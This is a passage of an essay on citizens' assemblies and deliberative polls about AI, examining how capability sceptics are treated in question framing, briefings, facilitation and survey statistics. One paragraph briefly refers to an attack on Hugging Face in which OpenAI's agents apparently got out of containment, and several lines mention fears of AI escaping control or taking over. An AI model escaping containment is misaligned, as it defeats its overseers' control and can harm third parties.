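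The drawbacks are more serious when the consultation is about AI itself, because the people whom an AI moderator puts off have views on the subject. Using the savings to consult more people will not bring them back. Organisers could offer both human-moderated and AI-moderated groups and let people choose when they sign up. They could also show participants the AI's summaries of their comments and let them correct any mistakes. A summary of 1,000 contributions can easily omit an objection that only three people made, so a person should read a random sample of the originals and check whether the summary includes the unusual points. The Swiss assembly avoided these problems by deliberating without AI.

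### Question and briefing

Some doubters who attend will find that the organisers have already settled the point they came to dispute. For example, Climate Assembly UK asked its members how Britain should meet its net zero target. Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against the country's net zero policies, complained that Parliament had chosen the target without asking the public or an assembly.

Climate Assembly UK could take its target as given, because a parliament is entitled to choose a target and then ask citizens how to reach it. But no parliament can decide that AI will be able to run an office by 2040. Organisers who ask "How should we prepare for superintelligence?" treat a disputed forecast as a policy, and a doubter can only object or keep quiet. The RSA asked its jurors a better question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" The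 words "if any" allowed them to answer "none". An assembly on advanced AI could similarly ask what, if anything, the government should do now about the possibility that AI will be able to do most office work unsupervised.

The briefing can also favour one side. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé. On the first day, Salathé explained the history of AI, how it works and what it takes to build. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the association CH++. These are sensible topics, and 57% of the survey's respondents trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But the centre describes no session in which experts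 disagreed about what AI can do.

The 39 members who completed a final questionnaire did not seem troubled by this, rating EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. However, a few doubters could still have been unhappy. If four members had given a rating of 3 and the other 35 had averaged about 10.6, the overall average would still have been 9.8. Organisers who want to know whether sceptics found the process fair should report sceptics' ratings separately.

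Members also said that they had become more favourable to AI. In Britain, Involve found that the share of Climate Assembly UK's members who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 46% to 56% during the assembly. Neither change proves that the organisers steered anyone, since people who learn about a subject may have good reasons to change their minds. EPFL had 137 volunteers who did not take part, many of whom missed out by chance in the lottery. If organisers question such people as well as members before and after the assembly, and allow for each person's chance of winning a place, they can distinguish the effect of the assembly from that of a month's news. They would still have to examine the briefing to judge whether it was fair.

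A fair briefing on a disputed capability should say who measured what and when, and report failures as well as successes. For example, a note on skilled work could report that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026. It should add that the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, that OpenAI sells the agents and measured the results itself, and that the company was cautious about the gain. These caveats would help members understand why a bookkeeper might not trust AI with the accounts even though it is improving quickly.

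Live demonstrations need the same care. A system that fails one time in ten will complete three attempts without a mistake 73% of the time (0.9³), so members who watch three successes learn little about its reliability. Over 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no mistake falls to about 12%. Members should choose the tasks, and someone should count the mistakes. The bookkeeper could bring some invoices with the customers' names removed. Either she or the people who laughed at her example will then have to qualify what they say about today's systems, depending on whether the AI handles every invoice correctly.

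Organisers often balance expert witnesses on risk alone. They might invite one researcher who fears that superintelligence will escape control and another who thinks companies can contain it. Both expect superintelligence, so a participant who doubts it would hear from no expert who shares her view. The panel also needs someone who doubts that AI will become so capable, and preferably two people, because capability doubters also disagree about danger. Introducing Stuart Russell simply as "the sceptic", for example, would mislead participants, because he doubts scaling but fears AGI.

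Giving each view equal time could make a fringe opinion look as if half the profession held it. Surveys of experts can give organisers a rough idea of how common a view is, provided that the surveys used the same definition of the capability. Some claims, such as whether AI can read an invoice, need no balance because members can check them. Forecasts need balance, and each witness should say what evidence would change her mind and who pays her salary. The RSA had an independent advisory group assess its jury's materials and format. An AI assembly could do the same, with at least one person in the group who doubts AI's capabilities, because people who share an assumption rarely notice it.

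### The first discussion

Before members discuss anything, organisers should ask them to write down privately what they expect AI to be able to do and by when. Otherwise a doubter may hear two confident speakers, decide she must have misunderstood something, and never mention her doubt.

Random seating can also leave a doubter without another doubter in her group. The Swiss members split into five working groups of about eight people on the third day. If six of the 40 had been firm doubters and the organisers had seated everyone at random, each doubter would have had a 35% chance of being the only one in her group. Facilitators can use the recruitment forms to put doubters in pairs without telling anyone why. Putting all six together would be worse, because the other groups would never hear from them.

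A facilitator can mishandle a dispute about AI's capabilities by letting it run all afternoon, or by answering every objection with "let's just assume it works". The Swiss members agreed to share speaking time fairly, which would restrain a sceptic who talks too much but would not help one whose point the facilitator keeps postponing.

Giving the dispute its own session early on, with a time limit, would be better. The facilitator asks members to name the task and the date they disagree about, since two people arguing over whether AI is "really intelligent" may agree about everything it can do. She writes down what evidence would settle the question and passes any factual points to the witnesses. When time is up, she asks everyone what the government should do if the bookkeeper is right, and then if the nurse is right. She has to give the two cases similar amounts of time, because if members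 spend three hours on powerful AI and ten minutes on unreliable AI, she has in effect decided the dispute for them.

Members should be able to reopen the question of how capable AI will become whenever a proposal depends on the answer. The bookkeeper and the nurse can both support the conditional law on safety tests without agreeing on when AI will reach the level that triggers it, so the facilitator can reasonably ask them to move on. But a proposal to retrain every office worker by 2030 depends mainly on whether AI will be able to do their jobs, so the facilitator would be wrong to call the bookkeeper's objection off-topic.

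A group's report can still leave out the views of its doubters. The Swiss members began drafting the preamble to their report on the first day, just after the expert's presentation and the politicians' session. According to the final version, all participants recognised AI's immense potential to improve society. In the survey before the assembly, 14% of respondents had disagreed that AI would significantly improve healthcare, which would be five or six people in a group of 40. Some people with these doubts may still have seen great potential for AI elsewhere. Others may not have volunteered, may have changed their minds, or may have disliked the sentence but let it pass. If members vote privately on each sentence, and those who disagree can add a short statement, readers will at least know whether everyone agreed.

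## What assemblies and online consultations have asked and found

Assemblies and online consultations have mostly not covered superintelligence so far, so participants who think it is impossible have had little chance to object to statements about it. Organisers have usually asked about chatbots, face recognition, or software that helps decide who gets a job or a home. Participants could disagree about how well such systems work, but they seldom had to say what AI might be able to do in 2040.

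### Three small groups

Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI in October 2023. According to Brookings, her partner was the Center for New Democratic Processes. Her team selected 40 adults at random from 21 states (Zhang 2024, *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*). The participants met by video over eight days, heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and considered four kinds of AI system, which use search histories, health records, pictures of faces and administrative data. According to George Washington University, their tasks were to assess the risks, work out who is accountable and decide what counts as harm.

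Members saw both benefits and dangers in these systems. They held users responsible for misusing AI, but more of them wanted developers and the organisations that deploy it to be held accountable when it causes harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not technology companies, to decide who was at fault. They agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's rights, even when it is "technically correct".

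That last conclusion doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A member who fears that face recognition will misidentify people can support the same accountability rule as one who fears it will correctly identify people at a lawful protest.

By the end, nearly all members felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does, though a person can feel well informed and still misjudge what AI can do. Zhang's article gives no figures on what members expected of future AI, although she had asked a national sample a question like this five years earlier.

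At about the same time, the British campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, selected by lottery from across England, spent several days at the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London around the government's AI Safety Summit. They questioned speakers and then wrote recommendations, including one for a global body to govern AI with citizens among its members. A panel this small can easily miss a minority opinion. Even if everyone invited had accepted, a view held by one person in ten would have had a 31% chance of being absent (0.9¹¹).

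The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had a broader brief than Zhang's. Its 40 members were to spend four days discussing their perceptions, concerns and expectations of AI and turning them into proposals for politicians and society. EPFL AI Center reports that 63% of the 734 respondents to a survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were concerned about malicious uses such as hacking (81%) and about telling real information from fakes (77%), and slightly fewer about job losses (59%).

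Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the choices, which corresponds to about 40% of respondents. The 40% is inferred from the figures for protecting personal data, which received 36.4% of the choices and was a priority for 68% of respondents.

None of the assembly's 20 proposals specifically addresses AI that escapes control. Members asked for a federal AI office, public education, money for retraining, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit ethical practice and a task force against cybercrime. They came closest in the preamble, where they called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own.

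The gap has several possible explanations. The 40 members may have been less concerned than the 734 respondents. They also had to reduce eight groups of issues to five, and it is easier to draft a proposal about copyright than about a machine that nobody can switch off. Some may have doubted that such a machine would ever exist. The EPFL AI Center's report doesn't show which explanation is right.

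The survey question closest to measuring views on capability was whether AI would replace or deeply transform the respondent's own job within five years. Of the respondents, 34% thought this likely and 39% unlikely, while the rest were unsure, had no job or gave no answer. But these answers are a poor measure of doubt about AI's capabilities. A bookkeeper who doubts them might still answer "likely" because her employer has bought a chatbot and she now spends her days correcting its mistakes.

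The assembly proposed taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. This would suit people who doubt AI's capabilities as well as those who expect much more from it, because no company would pay the tax if AI never became good enough to replace anyone. Officials would still have to work out which job losses were due to AI and which to a bad year for business.

### Measuring change in a deliberative poll

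Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise, a deliberative poll for Meta, on 28 and 29 October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the question "what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" A control group of 1,108 other people answered both surveys but did not deliberate.

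Participants considered 38 proposals, for instance on whether chatbots should seem human, remember past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. They read arguments for and against, talked in small groups of ten (Stanford CDDRL, *Navigating the Future of AI*), and questioned panels of competing experts. Participants in each country deliberated separately.

In all four countries, participants thought better of AI afterwards.

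| Country | Participants | Control group | Thought AI had a positive impact: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

These are the participants' own changes, and the forum may not have caused all of them. AI was in the news, and President Biden signed an executive order on it the day after the forum ended. Answering the first survey may also have prompted people to think about AI or try a chatbot. The control group went through the same weeks and the same surveys, so Stanford can subtract its change:

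effect of the forum = (participants' change) − (control group's change)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. If, for illustration, the share with a positive view rose by two points in the American control group, the estimated effect would be 4.6 − 2.0 = 2.6 points. If it rose by 4.6 points, the estimate would be zero, implying that the whole American rise would have happened anyway.

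Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change also adds uncertainty, because both are estimated from samples. If about a fifth of the people in each American group switched sides between the surveys, the margin of error would be roughly 4.4 points for the participants' change and 7.2 points for the difference between the groups. The participants' rise of 4.6 points would then be statistically significant on its own but not after the subtraction, even if the control group had not changed. On the same assumption, Spain's rise of 8.8 points would remain significant unless the Spanish control group had also risen by more than about two points.

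#### Who the control group stands for

A difference in differences gives the right answer only if participants, had they stayed at home, would have changed as much as the control group did. That is doubtful here, because the participants were all willing to spend a weekend talking about chatbots and the control group included many people who would not have been. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested, but only 39% of the 3,974 people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the 1,502 people in the control group completed the second survey.

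The standard remedy requires researchers to assign people to the two groups at random. They then survey everyone they invited, including those who never came, compare this whole group with the controls, and divide the difference by the turnout. If the result for all invited Americans had risen by one point more than the result for the controls, the effect on those who attended would be about 2.5 points (1 ÷ 0.406), assuming that the invitation alone changed nobody's mind. But Stanford did not ask invitees who stayed away to take the second survey, so nobody can make this calculation for the 2023 forum.

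We also can't learn about people who were never interested from the control group. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people to recruit for the forum, and two thirds did not express interest. Chang and colleagues call their results generalisable to the four populations because YouGov weighted them by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but it did not weight them by attitude to AI. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something like it, which seems high for a product less than a year old. This suggests that the forum attracted people who already liked the technology.

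#### What participants came to believe

Of the survey's statements about what chatbots can do, the one with the widest support across the four countries was that AI saves many companies a lot of time and resources by automating tasks. Agreement rose by 9.8 points in Spain but by 0.3 in Brazil. At the start, Americans agreed most with a statement that chatbots may misunderstand questions or give wrong answers, but by the end they agreed more with the one about saving time.

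Americans may still have expected mistakes. Agreement with both statements could have risen, since a tool can save a company time and still get one invoice in 20 wrong. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose by over 11 points among both Americans and Spaniards. Participants seem to have learned about AI's faults as well as its uses, and to have ended up liking it slightly more.

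Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who had not. Non-users were generally more cautious, for example about letting chatbots say offensive things, though the two groups' views usually ended up closer together. This comparison is the closest the forum came to reporting separately on doubters, but non-users are an imperfect stand-in for them, because many are just busy or uninterested and some of the firmest doubters use a chatbot every day.

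### Forums on AI agents

Stanford's later forums covered AI agents instead of chatbots. In October 2024, Stanford brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of about 1,000. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the participants' views on 19 proposals about how agents should deal with users and personalise what they do. Participants wanted agents to ask before remembering things about them and to be open about the tasks they complete. They were less comfortable with an agent that acts on its own without telling them.

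Views of AI's benefits improved markedly in several of the five countries, and more people used AI afterwards. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants also understood some facts about AI better, but still had trouble with technical points such as hallucination, where an AI makes things up. This combination is slightly worrying, because people who like AI more but don't understand that it makes things up lack one of the best reasons to doubt its current abilities.

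The industry-wide forum of November 2025 asked 503 people in the United States and India how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable. It was a joint project with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to such uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred one that asked about their culture to one that guessed it from their location or language.

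The demand for approval doesn't necessarily show doubt about capability. A woman who won't let an agent pay her bills without her approval might expect it to pay the wrong person. Or she might think it competent but distrust the company behind it, which could steer her towards its own products. Approval protects her in both cases, as long as she can tell a good payment from a bad one. Stanford and Meta's summaries don't separate the two reasons, though the companies would need to fix different things to address each.

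Another Stanford poll, held in October 2025, excluded generative AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which concerns software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. The Colorado sample was too small to detect any but very large changes.

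Stanford has announced a 2026 forum on agents, with more companies and a wider range of topics, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its AI work, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes no results from it. If the organisers keep to agents, the forum will be more relevant to advanced AI than the earlier ones. Participants in 2023 could reasonably think of AI as something that answers questions, but agents can now do hours of skilled work.

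### A list that participants could add to

The organisers wrote the proposals in all of Stanford's forums. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to influence technology, let participants write some of the proposals in its consultation. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how it consulted 1,000 Americans over two weeks in June 2023. CIP recruited them to match the population by age, sex, income and region. It asked them to complete a sentence about keeping the public safe from AI, which broke off at "I want to make sure…".

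Participants used a "wiki survey", a website that shows pairs of possible endings to the sentence. The participant picks the ending she prefers from each pair. She can also add her own ending, which later participants may see and vote on. The website ranks the endings by how often they win. CIP started with 92 statements, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. The 136 statements make 9,180 pairs, but the site can build a ranking from many people who each judge a few pairs.

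The five most popular statements all came from participants. If CIP's own statements had been just as likely to reach the top, the chance of this would have been only about 0.3%. This may be partly because statements added late collect fewer votes and can more easily end up with extreme scores. Still, a consultation limited to CIP's list would have missed what people cared about most.

The winner was a wish that people fully understand AI, because of the danger of relying too much on something they don't understand. People can vote for that whether or not they doubt AI's capabilities. At a later meeting with OpenAI, which had agreed to consider the results, six participants explained what they meant by relying too much. Some were afraid of trusting an AI that gives wrong answers. Others feared that a good AI would make people stop thinking for themselves, as satellite navigation has made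 them stop learning their way around. One expected AI to become better than people at every decision, and was afraid of losing control over their own life even if the decisions improved.

CIP concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The rankings are good evidence for this: a statement in favor of sufficient regulation came second, and one in favor of scrapping regulation and letting AI "run wild" came last. But the statement that AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" came third from last. Some people may have thought AI was not powerful enough to deserve the comparison. Others may have thought it was powerful but manageable, or marked the statement down because it doesn't finish the sentence.

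CIP grouped the statements into 15 categories. One, "Advanced AI", contained ten statements about dangers such as AI taking over or developing a survival instinct. It had the sixth-highest average score overall and the third-highest among the 11 categories that described a type of harm, behind misuse and unreliable performance. Superintelligence ranked lower in Clearer Thinking's survey, at 13th of 16 concerns. But a category's average depends on how well its statements were worded, and the other items differ between the two lists.

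#### How doubters can use the format

A doubter who agrees with nothing on the list can add to it. The bookkeeper could write that she wants to make sure "companies don't exaggerate what AI can do", and hundreds of strangers might then have to choose between her concern and one about AI taking over. A researcher who had never thought of her point would learn how many people shared it. In a fixed questionnaire, she could only rate the takeover as unlikely.

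The format has limits, though. The opening "I want to make sure…" is for expressing wishes, so there is no good way to finish it with "AI will never be that clever". CIP also removed statements it could not act on, such as one saying humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". A consultation on how to make AI safe can reasonably exclude a call to abandon it, but the person who wrote that statement would find that they had been invited to make only some kinds of changes to the agenda. Organisers could keep such statements in a separate list and publish how many there were.

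The votes don't measure belief either. If the bookkeeper chooses a statement about wrong answers over one about AI takeover, she may think takeover is impossible, preventable or less urgent, but the website records the same vote in each case.

### Present uses and advanced AI

The table below covers the processes with published survey or voting results, except for the Colorado poll, which was about predictive software.

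| Process | AI that participants considered | Closest result to a measure of capability beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly, 2023 | Four present uses, such as face recognition | Whether members felt able to explain what AI does |
| CIP consultation, 2023 | Mostly language models, with ten statements on advanced AI | Priority given to statements about unreliable AI |
| Meta forum, 2023 | Chatbots | Agreement that AI saves companies time, or gives wrong answers |
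| Five-country forum, 2024 | Agents | Agreement that agents save companies time |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Agents | Which tasks people would leave to an agent |
| Swiss survey and assembly, 2025 | AI in general | Whether AI would replace or transform the respondent's job |

Almost all of this concerns AI that people could already use. Advanced AI appears in ten of CIP's 136 statements, in a Swiss survey question on uncontrollable AI, and in a few lines of the Swiss preamble. None of the results in the table shows how many participants thought AI would ever match people at most intellectual work.

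The focus on the present is sensible because companies and legislatures can act on advice about chatbots now, and participants can test what the experts tell them. But some of the material ages quickly. In 2023, CIP recommended telling every user that a chatbot will not remember what they said the day before. A year later, Stanford asked people on three continents how an agent's memory of them should work.

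As a result, nobody knows how capability doubters respond to deliberation about advanced AI. After several days of evidence, they might become less doubtful, or hold the same view for better reasons. They might refuse a pollster's request to suppose that AI has a capability they reject, but agree when a neighbour asks. They might also drop out on the first day. Participants' warmer feelings about AI after a forum do not show which of these happens, because a person can come to like chatbots without expecting them to run an office.

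Stanford could find out with its existing methods. It would need to ask participants and controls, before and after the event, when, if ever, AI will be able to do most office work unsupervised. Then it would compare participants who first said "never" with controls who gave the same first answer.

The second comparison matters because some doubters will appear to change their minds whether or not they take part in the forum. Suppose 100 people in each group say "never" in the first survey, but 20 in each group are guessing and half of the guessers answer differently the next time. Ten people in each group would abandon "never" without having learned anything. If 25 participants abandon it, the forum accounts for about 15 of those changes.

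A forum is large enough to compare doubters who took part with doubters in a control group, but an assembly usually is not. If each group had 150 doubters, and 35% of participants and 20% of controls changed their answers, the difference of 15 percentage points would exceed the margin of error of about ten points. An assembly of 40 might have a dozen doubters, but it could let them explain at length what would convince them, which a forum held over one weekend cannot.

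### What should the public decide?

The lack of questions about future capability may be an oversight, but some people would defend it on principle. They think an assembly should decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and leave judgements about the technology to specialists.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (5 August 2026), Xiyue argues for a limited remit. In Xiyue's view, an assembly is well suited to deciding what people value and how much risk they will bear for it. It can also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It should not choose the response to an emergency as it unfolds, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do. Nor should it diagnose a technical incident, because the work is urgent and specialised, and sharing the details with members could be dangerous.

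This division of labour works well for the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers would establish how the agents got out, and an assembly could then judge whether OpenAI took enough care and told the public soon enough. But members could not rely on values alone, because a company is more to blame for an accident it should have foreseen. To decide what OpenAI should have foreseen, they would have to consider what its agents were known to be capable of at the time.

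Xiyue does not discuss forecasts, which fall somewhere between values and diagnosis. The essay's argument about time applies to them less strongly, since a forecast for 2040 can wait for an assembly's four weekends. The argument about secrecy applies in part, because much of the debate is public but some of the best evidence is not, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. The argument about expertise is the strongest of the three, because forty people who have heard a few talks are unlikely to predict AI's progress better than people who study it for a living.

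However, specialists disagree, so leaving the question to experts does not settle it. Someone still has to choose which experts to believe, and an assembly that never discusses that choice is accepting one made by someone else.

CIP's 2023 report recommends involving more people in testing AI systems and monitoring them after release, to better understand their risks and capabilities. This is convincing for present AI, because a bookkeeper knows what a muddled invoice looks like and a laboratory may never have tested its system on one like hers. Her experience is much less useful for predicting what AI will do in 2040, so the argument supports consulting the public about current AI more than about future AI.

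In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, also from 2026, the political theorist Landemore worries more about the public's absence than about an assembly's limits. She points to a statement signed in July by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. It called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentioned society only as a beneficiary. She would ask people everywhere what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

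Most of Landemore's questions would fit within Xiyue's limits, though she was not replying to Xiyue. They disagree more about speed. Xiyue counts slow, thoughtful work among an assembly's strengths, while Landemore fears there may not be time for it. She wants AI companies to begin with a consultation through their own chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, which could amend or replace the draft.

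Landemore's plan is poorly suited to doubters. Its urgency comes from forecasts that many of them reject, and people who think little of chatbots are the least likely to be using one when the questions appear. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because its contributors might not represent humanity, but replies that later generations built on early democratic constitutions and corrected their exclusion of women. That correction took a very long time, and women had to fight for it. The later stages of her plan are a better answer, if organisers recruit for them by lottery and allow people to reject the draft. She also warns that AI models tend to understate the world's moral diversity when they summarise it.

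#### When values are enough

A calculation shows which decisions an assembly can make on values alone. Suppose its members agree that a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the cost of a strict safety law. They should then support the law if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point (1 in 200). Suppose also that the law would halve P(H|C), the chance of catastrophe if AI gains capability C.

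Person A from the earlier example puts P(C) at 10% and P(H|C) at 50%. By A's estimates, the law reduces the risk by 0.10 × 0.50 × ½, or 2.5 percentage points, so A votes for it. A firmer doubter shares A's values and also puts P(H|C) at 50%, but puts P(C) at only 0.5%. By her estimates, the law reduces the risk by 0.005 × 0.50 × ½, or about 0.13 percentage points, so she votes against it. An assembly that discussed only values would have found that the two agreed completely, and it still would not have known whether to recommend the law.

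Now suppose that the law takes effect, and costs anything, only if AI reaches C. The benefit and the cost both have to be multiplied by P(C), so it cancels out. What remains is whether halving P(H|C), a reduction of 25 points, is worth more than half a point, and both of them say yes. This is why the bookkeeper and the nurse could agree on such a law. (If she puts P(C) at exactly zero, the law neither costs nor gains her anything.)

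An assembly can leave forecasts aside when a decision can wait until the capability arrives and somebody can recognise it in time, but not when the preparations take years. A government that wants inspectors able to test a very powerful AI in 2035 has to start training them well before then, and pay them even if no such AI is ever built. Members who vote on whether to fund the inspectors are relying on a forecast. They should see the range of expert forecasts, record their own, and say in their report how much more likely such an AI would have to be before the doubters among them would pay for inspectors.
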